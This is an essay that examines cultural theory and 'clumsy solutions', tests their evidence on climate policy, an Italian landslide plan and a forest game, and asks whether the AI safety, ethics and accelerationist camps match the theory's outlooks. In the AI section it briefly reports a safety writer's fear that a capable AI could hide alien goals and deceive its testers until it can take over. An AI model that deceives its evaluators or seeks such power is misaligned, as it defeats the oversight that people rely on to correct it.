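# Clumsy solutions: cultural theory as a model for polarized AI governance

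## Four ways of organizing social life and the argument for clumsy solutions

Much of the public argument over how to govern artificial intelligence (AI) is among three loosely organized camps. The AI safety camp worries mainly that advanced systems could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. The AI ethics camp worries mainly about present harms, injustice and the power of the companies that build AI. Accelerationists want those companies to move faster, with little or no added regulation.

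Cultural theory, which comes from anthropology and political science, offers an explanation of why such disputes last. It centrally claims that how people organize their dealings with one another shapes what they perceive and fear. The anthropologist Mary Douglas set out a first version in 1970, and Michael Thompson, Aaron Wildavsky, Steve Rayner and others turned it into a tool for studying public policy. In *Clumsy Solutions for a Complex World*, Verweij and Thompson (2006) used the theory to recommend that policymakers look for "clumsy" solutions, which respond to all the basic outlooks it distinguishes instead of building on a single one. The founding texts do not discuss AI, and whether the three camps match the theory's outlooks is an open empirical question.

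### Grid and group

The theory began with a disagreement that Douglas (2023) recalled in *A History of Grid and Group Cultural Theory*, a lecture from her last years. In the 1960s she had argued that people everywhere recoil from dirt and disorder. The sociologist Basil Bernstein objected that some people do not, such as a painter absorbed in his work, who minds disorder only on his palette and canvas. Douglas then asked how the need for order varies with the way people live together, and she borrowed a two-dimensional scheme Bernstein had made for families. In some of these families, age and sex settled who went to bed first and who washed the car. In others, the children could demand a reason for any rule and bargain over bedtime.

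*The Case for Clumsiness* (Thompson and Verweij, 2004), an early version of the 2006 book's opening chapter, defines the two dimensions more exactly. Group is the extent to which commitment to a social unit constrains what a person thinks and does. It is very high in a monastery, whose members give up private property on entry and depend on the community for all their needs. It is low among people who choose associates to suit their own interests and cannot count on them if their luck turns bad.

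Grid is the extent to which assigned roles constrain a person. It is high where sex, colour, descent, office or seniority decides who may do what, and low where people compete or bargain for their roles. Douglas describes grid as regulation, but on Thompson and Verweij's definition a new rule can lower grid, as when a law guarantees everyone an equal chance to compete for a post.

Each dimension takes a high or a low value, which gives four combinations:

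| | Low group | High group |
|---|---|---|
| High grid | Fatalism: binding roles, no group to rely on | Hierarchy: binding roles inside a bounded whole |
| Low grid | Individualism: negotiated roles, shifting networks | Egalitarianism: a bounded group without ranks |

A way of life is one of these combinations together with the beliefs that support it. People in a hierarchical setting see nature as stable up to limits that experts can discover, and human beings as deeply flawed but redeemable by firm institutions. A fair share follows rank or, in modern versions, need as experts assess it. Their way to handle a risk is to find the limit and pass laws that keep everyone inside it. (Douglas later renamed this type "positional", because the word "hierarchy" drew so much hostility.)

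Individualists see nature as resilient and people as self-seeking. They think it is fair for those who put the most in to get the most out, and they prefer to deal with risk by trial and error in free markets. Egalitarians see nature as fragile and interconnected, and people as caring until markets and hierarchies corrupt them. They want equal outcomes, not just an equal start, and strict precaution so that nobody is allowed to impose a danger on others.

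Fatalists see no pattern in nature, expect others to be untrustworthy and do not expect life to be fair. Thompson and Verweij treat this as a reasonable response to a bad position. They explain it with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Players who meet repeatedly can trust first and retaliate later, which is how individualists behave. Someone who expects only one encounter and has no evidence of the other player's good faith does best to betray. Douglas calls people in this position isolates. Her examples include prisoners, the very poor and the Queen of England, who was closely constrained by protocol.

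The types describe settings more than personalities. In *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*, Verweij, Senior and colleagues (2015) note that one person can follow different ways of life in different contexts, and that people change their outlook when experience differs too much from what that outlook led them to expect. Thompson and Verweij also assume that social life is "fractal", meaning that the same four forms compete inside a household, a firm, a ministry and an international treaty system. Much of the later argument depends on that assumption.

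### Why exactly four?

Critics ask why cultural theory divides grid and group only once each if both run continuously from low to high. Adding a middle value to both would yield nine types. Thompson and Verweij concede in a note that this complaint is reasonable. In the same note, they compare the types to reef knots and granny knots, which cannot be placed along a dimension because a dimension measures differences of degree.

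Their reply rests on a 1980 article by Manfred Schmutzer and Wyllis Bandler in the *Journal of Cybernetics*. According to Thompson and Verweij, Schmutzer and Bandler replaced grid with a contrast between openness and closedness, and group with one between weak and strong connectedness. They then expressed the possible ways of organizing as a "transaction matrix", which had only four solutions, and these matched the theory's ways of life. If that is right, the types are separate kinds to begin with, and grid and group are just convenient measures for telling them apart.

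The problem remained after that reply. In 2015 Verweij and colleagues wrote that it "has long worried" the theory's supporters, and they proposed another solution. Networks of neurons commonly work by thresholds, so the brain may register each dimension as simply high or low, even where the underlying social facts vary by degrees. To test this, they planned two brain-scanning studies with about 20 participants each. Such a threshold would tell us something about how people perceive social situations, but it would not show that only four stable ways of organizing exist. Under the proposal, the threshold can also differ from person to person.

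Douglas was less strict about the number. She wrote that there might be a hundred or a million types of cultural bias, but that "three, four or five" kinds of social environment are enough for explanation, and that four makes a model both compact and comprehensive. Thompson himself had included a fifth type, the hermit, who withdraws from all social ties. Thompson and Verweij add that many social scientists have arrived at similar short lists, such as Max Weber's market and bureaucracy, and they treat the overlap as support for their own list. The overlap is fair evidence that the list is short. But a demand to include every voice requires a complete list, and Douglas's practical reason for choosing four is weaker support for completeness than a proof would be.

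### Three stories about the climate

Thompson and Verweij apply the theory to the climate debate as it stood in 2004 and find three policy stories, each with a setting, a villain, heroes and a moral.

| | Profligacy (egalitarian) | Lack of global planning (hierarchical) | Much ado about nothing (individualist) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | A fragile planet on which everything connects | A global commons that nobody has reason to spare by acting alone | A robust and bountiful natural world |
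| Villain | The profit motive, the pursuit of growth and the unequal structure of rich societies | Governments, firms and individuals who doubt the need for treaties and expert planning | Naive idealists, and bureaucrats in search of bigger budgets |
| Heroes | Protest groups that have seen through "progress" | Dispassionate scientists, civil servants and enlightened politicians | Sceptical scientists, leaders who resist alarm, inventors of cheaper and cleaner technology |
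| Moral | Strict precaution, drastic emission cuts in rich countries, simpler lives and local decisions | All governments agree who must cut, by how much and when, then enforce it at home | Business as usual, provided that it is innovative |

The theory does more than sort opinions, because it links them to how the groups that hold them are organized. Earth First!, the radical environmental group that represents the egalitarian story, described itself as "a tribe without chiefs" and had no professional staff. The United Nations Development Programme, itself a large bureaucracy, called in 1999 for a global central bank and a world environment agency. Roger Bate of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, wanted no government action beyond an end to subsidies and other market distortions until the science improved. Thompson and Verweij also observe that the views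 of Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth became more technocratic as the groups became more hierarchical. These examples illustrate the theory well but don't test it, since the theorists picked organizations that fit.

Thompson and Verweij say that no story is simply wrong or completely right, because each focuses on the aspects of the problem that its own form of organization could solve. People who hold different stories also disagree about what counts as evidence. For instance, egalitarians dismiss economic theory as a cover for inequality, while individualists dismiss egalitarians' ecology as amateur science. Douglas concludes that in such a quarrel "no new facts will resolve the issues".

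That goes too far, and Thompson and Verweij partly admit it. In a note they exempt policy arguments that would require water to flow uphill or the sun to circle the earth. But their own individualist story contains claims closer to such impossibilities than they allow. For example, measurement can settle whether volcanoes and termites emit far more greenhouse gas than human beings do. The theory is strongest on questions such as how much a society should pay now to protect people later, where the facts leave room for more than one reasonable answer.

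### From four outlooks to one recommendation

The argument for clumsiness starts from this picture and runs in five steps.

1. The same few outlooks recur in every policy dispute, and their holders will never fully agree, because they start from different premises. This is an empirical claim.
2. Each outlook holds some experience and wisdom that the others miss. This claim is partly empirical and partly a judgement about what counts as wisdom.
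3. Each outlook expresses how a significant part of the public thinks people should live. This is empirical, and surveys could test it.
4. Each way of life needs the others in order to last. This is a causal claim about societies and organizations.
5. Policymakers should therefore hear every outlook and combine them. This is the normative conclusion.

Steps 2 to 4 appear in almost these words in the 2006 journal article *Clumsy Solutions for a Complex World* (Verweij, Douglas and colleagues), which has the same title as the book.

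Thompson and Verweij devote most of their argument to how these ways of organizing depend on one another. A purely egalitarian group has no leader or vote to settle quarrels and must keep seeking consensus, so it tends to become deadlocked or expel dissenters. It also forbids anything that would make some members richer, which keeps production low. Hierarchies can settle quarrels by promoting people, demoting them or moving them sideways. But without individualists and egalitarians to distrust them, officials drift into corruption, arbitrary rule and tunnel vision. Individualists need someone to enforce contracts, and someone else to protest when inequality grows so large that competition stops being open.

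Even fatalism is useful to the other outlooks in this account. Its passivity makes hierarchical control possible, its victims keep egalitarians indignant, and its "suckers" keep markets supplied. Thompson and Verweij concede in a note that fatalism does not depend on the others in return. It can sustain itself, as a poverty trap does, so the journal article's claim that each outlook needs all the others is too broad.

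Early versions of the theory predicted that closed egalitarian communities would be poor, badly led and anxious about defectors. Douglas reports that studies of Jewish fundamentalist groups in Israel found communities that did not fit this description. The state subsidized their young members' education and exempted them from military service, and their leaders had less cause to fear defection. These groups lasted with help from an outside hierarchy, the state, which is roughly what one would expect if different ways of organizing social life depend on each other.

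The recommendation to seek clumsy solutions rests on at least one value. Thompson and Verweij state it openly when they call clumsiness the condition to strive for "if we value democracy". Ignored citizens withdraw their trust or force their way in, as protesters did at the World Trade Organization's meeting in Seattle. A reader who values democracy has a good reason to want every outlook heard.

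A harder problem is the step from whole societies to single policies. The ways of life can depend on one another across a society without every policy containing every outlook. To use an example that is not from the literature, a country might run air traffic control by rank and rule and leave restaurants to competition. Each arrangement is lopsided, yet the country as a whole may hold all the ways of life in balance. The argument would hold for single policies if social life were fractal, with the four ways of life in conflict in every domain, but Thompson and Verweij postulate this and do not demonstrate it.

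The recommendation also has a modest and an ambitious form. In the modest form, policymakers must take "some sort of account" of each outlook, which an official could do by listening to an objection and explaining why it fails. In the ambitious form, successful policies creatively combine all the outlooks. The predictions also differ in strength. According to the 2006 article, successful solutions "tend to" combine perspectives, while according to the summary of Verweij and Thompson's book, governance failure "inevitably" follows when decision-makers exclude one. A single lasting policy that excluded an outlook would refute the summary's claim but not the article's.

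Either version needs a measure of success that does not include acceptance by all sides, or clumsy policies will succeed by definition. The argument so far supports listening to all sides, but only a record of cases can show whether combining their views works better than choosing one. In *Clumsy solutions and climate change*, Verweij (2022) judged that seven predictions about climate policy had held up over time.

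### Clumsy, elegant and wicked

The law professor Michael Shapiro coined the term "clumsy institution" in a 1988 article on the selection of judges. Thompson and Verweij explain that he wanted to escape the idea that people facing contradictory definitions of a problem must choose one and reject the rest. They contrast clumsiness with elegance. An elegant policy optimizes around one definition of the problem and excludes the others. They count cost-benefit analysis and probabilistic risk assessment among elegant tools because each reduces a dispute to a single scale.

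Elegant solutions are a mistake only for some problems. In 1973 the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber described "wicked" problems, in which people dispute the definition of the problem and no test of a solution is conclusive. Social problems, they wrote in a passage that Solving for Pattern's *Clumsy solutions to wicked problems* reprints, are never solved, only "re-solved" over and over again. An analyst cannot optimize until someone has decided what to optimize, and in a wicked problem people disagree about that. Steve Rayner, in lecture notes on the same page, grants that rational-choice methods have worked well on more straightforward problems. The case for clumsiness is therefore strongest where people disagree about what the problem is, and much weaker where they agree on the goal and lack only the means.

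In a 2009 post for the RSA, a British charity that works on social questions, Matthew Taylor counted the ways to fall short of including all four voices. Of the 15 possible combinations of one or more voices, 14 leave at least one out: four single voices, six pairs and four sets of three. Taylor expected single-voice cultures to be volatile and to collapse spectacularly, and he gave the unbridled individualism of London's financial district as an example. He thought sets of three were reasonably stable but still deficient, like public services that run on rank and public spirit and leave no room for initiative.

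The arithmetic is correct, but it is less certain which of the 14 categories a real case belongs in. Taylor describes the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, as a mixture of hierarchy and egalitarianism, while Thompson and Verweij present it as following the logic of the hierarchical story.

Fatalists also complicate the count. Thompson and Verweij tell three climate stories rather than four because, they say, a fatalism with a voice would no longer be fatalism. Yet they define clumsy institutions as those that exclude none of the four voices, and they list the fatalist's "why bother?" among them. Read literally, this definition requires policymakers to include a voice that, according to the theory, does not exist. Taylor avoids the problem by asking policymakers only to recognize fatalism, not to have fatalists take part. Three active voices can be combined in seven ways, six of which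 leave out at least one voice.

But recognition can mean little in practice. Douglas observes that nobody asks isolates for their opinion, and she traces much of their apathy to circumstances such as the loss of land or work. A consultation that includes only the people who turn up would miss isolates and could still look complete.

### Three routes to clumsiness

How should policymakers produce a clumsy solution? Thompson and Verweij describe three routes, and each reflects one of the active ways of life.

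On the egalitarian route, everyone with a stake argues openly until they find a solution that all accept. Nobody has an advantage in information, training or rhetorical skill, or pursues a private interest. On the hierarchical route, officials and scientific experts listen to ordinary people, sort the good arguments from the bad and assemble a solution from above. Individualists would rely on checks and balances, with rules that force rival organizations to answer one another's criticisms. A workable policy may then emerge that nobody planned or had to agree on.

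The routes can lead to different results. Deliberation that must end in agreement gives every participant a veto. Expert synthesis lets one party decide which arguments to keep, so it can produce the kind of elegant solution it was meant to replace. Adversarial rules avoid both problems but favour organizations that can afford to keep fighting. Thompson and Verweij expect no route to succeed alone and recommend a flexible mixture suited to each situation. They offer no rule for choosing the mixture, and people who disagree about the policy will presumably disagree about the mixture too.

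They find it hard to see how undemocratic regimes could generate clumsy solutions at all. Rayner saw difficulties in democracies too. He said that voters and the media expect policymakers to fix problems, so it is "a hard sell" for a politician to announce that she will wait for a clumsy solution to emerge. Policymakers also keep demanding a scientific bottom line, though by Rayner's account they rarely use it when they decide.

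## Case studies, forecasts and experiments outside AI

The politician in Rayner's example would have an easier job if she could show that clumsy policies work better than the alternatives. As evidence, cultural theorists have offered case histories, a set of climate forecasts, a decision process they helped run in an Italian town, and a laboratory game.

### Cases from the 2006 book

Verweij and colleagues sort the nine case studies in their 2006 book into "Elegant Failures" and "Clumsy Solutions". The failures are the Kyoto Protocol, Himalayan hydropower, Dutch anti-discrimination policy, Russia's move to a market economy and seat-belt laws. The solutions are American gun control, floods in Hungary, water in California and the Internet. Gun control is an odd fit for the second group because the chapter, according to its subtitle, is about a deadlock "and How to Break It", so its solution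 was still a proposal.

Of the nine, the Internet is the closest to AI. *Inclusive by Design* (Tranvik and Thompson, 2006) traces it to the 1960s, when the Pentagon, worried that a nuclear attack would destroy its communications, commissioned research on how to protect them. The researchers proposed spreading the crucial functions over a network with no centre, which, like a spider's web, would hold together even with many holes in it. That required computers to exchange information without a central hub, which they first did in October 1969. Other histories put more weight on the aim of letting researchers share scarce computers. A military hierarchy therefore funded a network without ranks. Other ways of life appear in the later history, when volunteer engineers settled technical standards in open meetings and companies competed to sell access and services.

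It is less clear that anyone heard and responded to all these ways of life when the Internet was designed. In Tranvik and Thompson's account of its origins, one client defined the problem and experts designed a system to solve it, which is close to the definition of an elegant solution. Egalitarians and individualists found uses for the system afterwards. If that counts as being included, a policy can be clumsy without anyone consulting the people it affects. It is also hard to judge whether the Internet succeeded. Its original goal of surviving a nuclear war has not been tested, and people who call it a success usually mean that it spread.

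### The Kyoto forecast

The book's first example of failure is the Kyoto Protocol, which set emission targets for developed countries. Verweij discussed it in *Is the Kyoto Protocol Merely Irrelevant, or Positively Harmful* (2006), but he and Thompson had already explained in June 2004 why they thought it could not work. Its supporters assumed that preventing climate change was an expensive public good (something that benefits everyone, including those who do not pay for it) and that only a binding treaty among all governments could provide it. This approach left out individualists, who would have looked for competition that could make emission cuts cheap or even profitable.

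They measured whether governments ratified the treaty and complied with it. They wrote that the effort had "finally collapsed" in December 2003, when it became clear that Russia would keep opposing the treaty. They also wrote that very few of the countries that had ratified it were meeting their obligations.

The treaty had not collapsed when they wrote. Russia ratified it five months later, on 18 November 2004, and it entered into force on 16 February 2005, according to *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, an entry in the treaty database of WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property. According to UN News' *UN's Kyoto treaty against global warming comes into force* (2005), at least 55 countries had to ratify, including developed countries that together produced more than 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United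 States withdrew its support in 2001, the treaty needed Russia's 17 per cent to reach that threshold.

A forecast that depends on one government's decision would normally tell us little about a general theory. This one tells us more because Thompson and Verweij had used the collapse to illustrate their claim that no single perspective can succeed alone. For a few months, they were using the theory to explain a collapse that did not happen.

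The treaty's critics have a better case when they argue that it achieved little once in force. The James Martin Institute (2007), the Oxford centre that Rayner directed, argued that Kyoto had produced "only an illusion of action". It also called the treaty "doomed from the beginning", a phrase that Thompson and Verweij had used in 2004 to explain why it would never take effect. By 2007 the treaty had taken effect, and the institute used the phrase to explain why it was useless.

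Other researchers disagree about how harshly to judge the Kyoto Protocol. One, interviewed for Climate Foresight's *No, it wasn't successful*, accepted that the treaty had not significantly reduced emissions, but thought it unfair to call it a complete failure because it showed that governments could agree on climate goals and even fulfil them. Nada Maamoun, whom Climate Foresight's *Kyoto Protocol* presents on the opposite side, points to positive outcomes in her own research.

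Kyoto's fate is one of the seven climate predictions that Verweij judged in 2022 to have held up. They are claims of different kinds:

| Subject of the prediction | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| The major perspectives among stakeholders | Classification |
| The fate of the Kyoto Protocol | Forecast |
| The feasibility of international emissions trading | Forecast |
| The possibility of making renewable energy competitive | Forecast |
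| The need for domestic government action to achieve this | Claim about causes |
| The effectiveness of a nonbinding global treaty | Claim about causes |
| The need to explore adaptation, carbon capture and geoengineering | Recommendation |

A recommendation to explore carbon capture cannot be proved wrong in the way a prediction of a treaty's collapse can. The favourable verdict on the Kyoto prediction holds only if the prediction was about the treaty's results, because the June 2004 statement about ratification was false. Verweij was also judging predictions he had helped to make.

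The two predictions about renewable energy are the best evidence on the list. One was that clean energy would become competitive. Individualists already expected this, as Thompson and Verweij reported in 2004, so that prediction alone would vindicate individualism rather than a mixture of views. The other was that governments would have to act at home to bring it about. Neither a believer in free markets nor a believer in a global treaty was likely to make both predictions. Solar and wind power did become cheap, after years of public subsidy.

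Thompson and Verweij observed that governments had ratified and carried out very few costly global treaties, if any. Someone who knew that record could have predicted trouble for the Kyoto Protocol without using cultural theory.

Kyoto also may not have been the one-sided policy that the diagnosis requires. Depledge (2022), in *The "top-down" Kyoto Protocol?*, reviewed the history of the negotiations and found the common description of the treaty as "top-down" misleading to the point of caricature, because nobody imposed the emission targets on governments. The members of the European Union, for instance, each had a target of an 8 per cent cut under the treaty but bargained among themselves over how to share the cuts. Luxembourg agreed to cut its emissions by 28 per cent, while Portugal could increase its emissions by 27 per cent.

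A bargain among governments may still be hierarchical in form, so Depledge's finding does not by itself refute the diagnosis. Emissions trading is a bigger problem for it. Trading is a competitive process for making cuts cheaper, which is what Thompson and Verweij said the climate effort had failed to promote, and UN News carried a statement in 2005 that many businesses were keen to join the new markets. Taylor reads Kyoto as hierarchical and egalitarian. If the trading schemes are included, all three active voices are present, and Kyoto starts to look like a clumsy policy rather than the theory's favourite example of failure.

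### A landslide plan in Nocera Inferiore

Cultural theorists avoid some of these problems when they design a process themselves, because they must identify the perspectives before they know the result. They did this in Nocera Inferiore, a town in southern Italy at risk from landslides on Monte Albino. An emergency commissariat had received €2.7 million, later raised to €7.2 million, and proposed new structural protection works, according to the timeline in weADAPT's *Co-designed nature-based solution in Nocera Inferiore, Italy*. In 2010 the European research project SafeLand opened the decision to the public.

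*Compromise not consensus* (Scolobig, Thompson and Linnerooth-Bayer, 2016) describes the procedure, in which a group of selected residents held a series of meetings alongside activities open to anyone. The organizers drew out the residents' different definitions of the problem, and experts then prepared policy options to match them. The residents used these options to work towards a joint recommendation, so the experts had a large part but did not choose the answer. The aim, as the title indicates, was a compromise, and participants could support the same measures while keeping their own views of why they were needed. This differs from the egalitarian route to clumsiness, which requires everyone to come to agree.

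The process produced a compromise plan in 2011. According to weADAPT's timeline, the search for a company to build it lasted from 2012 to 2018, when construction began on a nature-based scheme, which relies partly on natural processes for protection. The plan showed some durability by surviving that wait. But agreement and the start of construction don't show that the plan reduced landslides or deaths, and no similar town went through an ordinary expert process for comparison. The larger budget might also have made a compromise easier, whatever the method.

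Ney and Verweij (2015), in *Messy institutions for wicked problems*, compared 17 widely used decision procedures to see which could best start the kind of dialogue that leads to clumsy solutions. They rated six as most likely to succeed and seven as least likely, and suggested improvements to the remaining four, which "almost" met the criteria.

This ranking is more specific than the advice to mix all three routes, and an official could use it to choose a procedure. It is weaker as evidence, because Ney and Verweij took their criteria from cultural theory. If the theory is mistaken about what makes policies succeed, the ranking will be too. Its value is as a prediction that someone could now test by checking whether decisions made with the six favoured procedures turn out better than those made with the seven others.

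### The forest game

In *A game of common-pool resource management* (Bednarik, Bayer and colleagues, 2019), 320 students in Vienna played a computer game in 64 groups of five. Each group shared a forest of 80 trees for 20 rounds, and players earned €0.10 for every tree they cut. After each round, the number of standing trees doubled and five more grew, up to the limit of 80.

A group did best by leaving 38 trees, which brought back 42 for the next round. By that arithmetic, a group that did this until the last round and then cut everything would harvest 878 trees, compared with 175 for a group that cut everything every round. But a player who holds back leaves trees for the others to take, and in the first round 57 of the 64 groups cut down the whole forest.

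Only some groups could talk in a chat box. In most versions the trees also absorbed rain, and when too few were left, a flood reduced the players' earnings. Communication made the biggest difference. Groups that could chat kept an average of 30.5 per cent of their trees, against 1.6 per cent for groups that could not. Groups facing floods kept 27.5 per cent, against 10.8 per cent for groups without that risk, but final earnings did not differ significantly between the two.

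After the game, players filled in a questionnaire that scored them from 1 to 10 on each of the theory's four outlooks. Groups with higher average egalitarian scores had kept more of the forest, and groups with higher individualist or fatalist scores had kept slightly less. This supports a modest link between worldview and behaviour. Bednarik described it as "not a strong effect" to IIASA (2016), the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, where the project was based. Bednarik and colleagues point out that the influence may also work in the other direction, since success in managing a forest together could make players respond more strongly to egalitarian values.

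The theory did not clearly predict the pattern either. Bednarik and colleagues wrote that it was difficult to predict the direction of the correlations, because no earlier study had connected the two fields, but then described the result as in line with the theory's predictions. In the 2016 account, the tendency was "exactly" what cultural theory would predict, but the negative scores were the individualist and hierarchical ones, with no mention of fatalism. If the theory fits both lists of negative scores, its fit with the results is only weak evidence for it.

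The study's main limitation as a test of clumsiness is that the researchers did not compare mixed groups with uniform ones. Taken at face value, the correlation suggests that an all-egalitarian group would do best. Bednarik and colleagues have a plausible explanation: individualists rely on incentives, hierarchists on rules and egalitarians on norms, and the game offered no special incentives or rules. A mixed group might therefore do better in a setting that offers them. But the same explanation implies that one way of life can be enough in some settings, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in the summary of Verweij and colleagues' book that excluding a perspective always brings failure.

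### Choosing cases after the outcome

Most of the evidence for clumsy solutions comes from people who knew how a policy had turned out before they labelled it. Thompson and Verweij are open about this. "With the benefit of hindsight", they judged that Britain's former Ministry of Agriculture, the World Trade Organization, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and most national aid agencies were not clumsy enough. The ministry is gone, but the trade organization and the climate panel still exist more than two decades later. Either lopsided institutions can last, or these two were clumsier than they looked, and the theory leaves room for both answers. (The original complaint was that such institutions erode democracy, which is harder to measure than survival.)

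The layout of the 2006 book has the same weakness:

| | Failure | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Elegant policy | Five chapters | No chapters |
| Clumsy policy | No chapters | Four chapters, including the gun-control proposal |

This selection can't show whether clumsy policies succeed more often than elegant ones, because that requires knowing how many clumsy policies fail and how many elegant ones work. The book lists seat-belt laws as a failure, but road-safety authorities generally count them as a success, which would make them an obvious candidate for the empty cell at the top right.

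A result can also follow from how the terms are defined. An IIASA article reports that the institute's research found clumsy policies to be the robust ones, while others met so much opposition that they often never took effect or did not last. The article defines a clumsy solution as one that all groups can more or less agree with. Such a policy will meet less opposition whether or not cultural theory is true.

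Defenders can reasonably reply that the label need not depend on the outcome, because an analyst can find out who took part in a decision, and whether officials answered them, before anyone knows how it will end. The organizers at Nocera Inferiore worked in that order, and some of the climate forecasts also came before the events. Defenders can add that case histories can show how an excluded group goes on to block a policy, which a statistical comparison might miss. I find no fault in this as a description of what the theorists could do, but most of the published cases do not follow it. Kyoto also shows that informed readers can disagree about which voices a policy includes.

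A fair test would use cases selected without regard to their results, such as every landslide plan that the towns of one region adopted in a given decade. At least two people who did not know the outcomes would read documents from the time and separately record which ways of life officials had heard and answered. The researchers would decide in advance when to assess the plans, which measures to use and what results would count against the theory. They could use measures such as deaths, costs and whether the works still stood after ten years, but not whether the parties accepted the plan. They would also have to compare towns with similar budgets. If clumsy and elegant plans did equally well, that would cast doubt on even the weaker claim that successful policies only tend to combine perspectives.

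The forest game could be used to test clumsy solutions experimentally. The IIASA team hoped to add policies that each suit one worldview, such as private ownership for individualists or harvest limits imposed from above for hierarchists. Researchers could randomly assign groups to one of these policies or to a combination, then compare the trees left standing and the money earned.

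## Texts and surveys on whether the AI camps fit the theory

Testing clumsy solutions on AI policy first requires knowing which ways of life the parties to the dispute represent. The obvious guess is that the AI safety camp is hierarchical, the AI ethics camp egalitarian and the accelerationists individualist. Workers and users who see no way to influence how AI affects them would be the fatalists.

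You On AI Field Guide's *Grid-Group Typology*, an unsigned entry in an online reference work, makes this same match and calls it uncomfortably accurate. The entry offers no data, so the match is only a hypothesis, but it can be tested. If it is right, each camp's writings should contain the matching story, and people with the matching worldview should tend to share the camp's opinions.

### One text from each camp

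Thompson and Verweij's template for the climate stories also works for AI. For the safety camp, one suitable text is *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) by Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side. For the ethics camp, *AI Policy for Whom?* (Ericson, Carli and colleagues, 2025) proposes an openly anti-capitalist approach to AI policy. Virginia Dignum, who co-wrote it, debated Häggström in 2023. The best-known accelerationist text is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

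The table applies the template to all three. It is an illustration, not a published finding.

| | Safety (Häggström) | Ethics (Ericson and colleagues) | Accelerationist (Andreessen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Machines able to take over the world may be only years away, and nobody has a convincing plan for giving them human values | Large corporations shape the rules for AI, and the law treats people as self-sufficient individuals | More technology can solve any material problem |
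| Villain | An AI that hides its alien goals until it is strong enough to win | Capital, which lobbies for weak rules and leaves society to bear the costs | Stagnation, fear, and the regulators and critics who spread them |
| Heroes | Researchers working on how to align AI with human values | Citizens with democratic control over technology, and regulators who confront business | Entrepreneurs and engineers, the "builders" |
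| Moral | Solve alignment, and perhaps slow AI development as well | Redistribute wealth and power, and put AI infrastructure under democratic control | Build faster and trust free markets |

The closest match is between Andreessen and individualism. He describes markets as "an inherently individualistic way to achieve superior collective outcomes". Ericson and colleagues fit egalitarianism almost as well. They blame unequal power, and they object that the European Union's AI Act mainly addresses harm to individual users and neglects harm to communities. However, they rely on regulators more than the egalitarians in the climate story, who preferred local decisions.

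Häggström fits the theory least well. He trusts technical experts, as a hierarchist would. But hierarchists think the world is safe up to a limit that experts can find, and he doubts that experts can find it. He argues that even a small error in an AI's values could be disastrous, and that a capable AI might deceive the people testing it. This view and his remedy of slowing down are closer to the egalitarian picture of a fragile world. His villain is also a machine, whereas the villains in all three climate stories are people, institutions or social arrangements. Cultural theory explains fears largely by whom they allow people to blame, so it explains less of a story like this.

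### Three manifestos compared

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared texts from the three camps more systematically. They chose one foundational text for each, looking for prominent organizations that publish manifesto-style documents:

- *The Problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established organization concerned with human extinction from AI.
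- Andreessen's manifesto, because accelerationists have fewer formal organizations.
- *Research Philosophy* (2022), from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a well-known group of AI critics.

For each text, they asked what future it describes, who wins and loses, which values matter, how AI fits into the history of science and technology, and whether people can still change AI's course.

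The answers come close to the theory's three active ways of life. MIRI wants governments to agree on a worldwide "off switch" for the development of superintelligent AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that MIRI favours technocratic government and central coordination. Andreessen puts entrepreneurs and markets ahead of collective oversight. DAIR wants communities affected by technology to help direct research, be paid for taking part, and be free to refuse harmful systems.

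This is the best textual support for the mapping, partly because Oldenburg and Papyshev were not looking for it. They used the framework of "sociotechnical imaginaries", a term from science and technology studies for shared visions of the future that technology should bring about. But they chose manifestos, which state a position in its purest form, and one text cannot show how much the members of a camp disagree. They had also sorted the camps by view of AI risk before they began, so the comparison could not have revealed a different set of camps.

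Their use of the word "fatalistic" can mislead readers who know cultural theory. They apply it to all three narratives, because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. A fatalist in cultural theory expects no remedy to work. MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR all demand drastic action, so none is fatalist in that sense. The comparison therefore has no example of fatalism, the fourth way of life, as one would expect if fatalists do not write manifestos.

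Oldenburg and Papyshev also differ from cultural theorists in concluding that governments should move beyond all three visions and judge policies by their practical consequences. A supporter of clumsy solutions would reply that people in the three camps disagree about which consequences matter.

### Disagreements inside the camps

The safety camp is the hardest to map onto the theory. Some of its members want a government agency to license the most powerful models on expert advice, which is a hierarchical remedy. Others belong to volunteer groups such as PauseAI, which hold street protests, demand a halt, and look egalitarian in both message and methods. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has criticized safety proposals that rely on central control. In 2025 she argued for approaches that leave room for experiment and competition, a concern individualists would recognize.

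If the safety camp contains all three active ways of life, a government that adopts licensing sides with one part of the camp rather than satisfying all of it.

Cultural theorists could answer that they expect this, since they hold that the same forms of organization compete at every level of social life. That answer is consistent, but it means a camp would confirm the theory whether it matched one way of life or contained all of them. To make the mapping testable, its supporters would have to say in advance which groups should be uniform and which should be mixed.

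In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) object to dividing the debate into camps at all. An open letter in March 2023 had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems and gathered more than 30,000 signatures. Other researchers criticized the letter for neglecting harms that AI was already causing, and many observers came to see two hostile sides. Bristow and colleagues regard those sides as stereotypes. They list many other groups, including open-source developers, security professionals, libertarians and people outside the rich countries, and point out that political and demographic identities cut across all of them.

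Bristow and colleagues also find much common ground between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. Both sides tend to think that technology companies do not take their responsibilities seriously enough, that AI needs strong regulation, and that early design mistakes will be hard to reverse. The main difference they find is in how likely each side thinks it is that AI will escape human control. The two sides also differ in values. Safety researchers tend to reason about the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers tend to reason about those who already bear the heaviest burdens.

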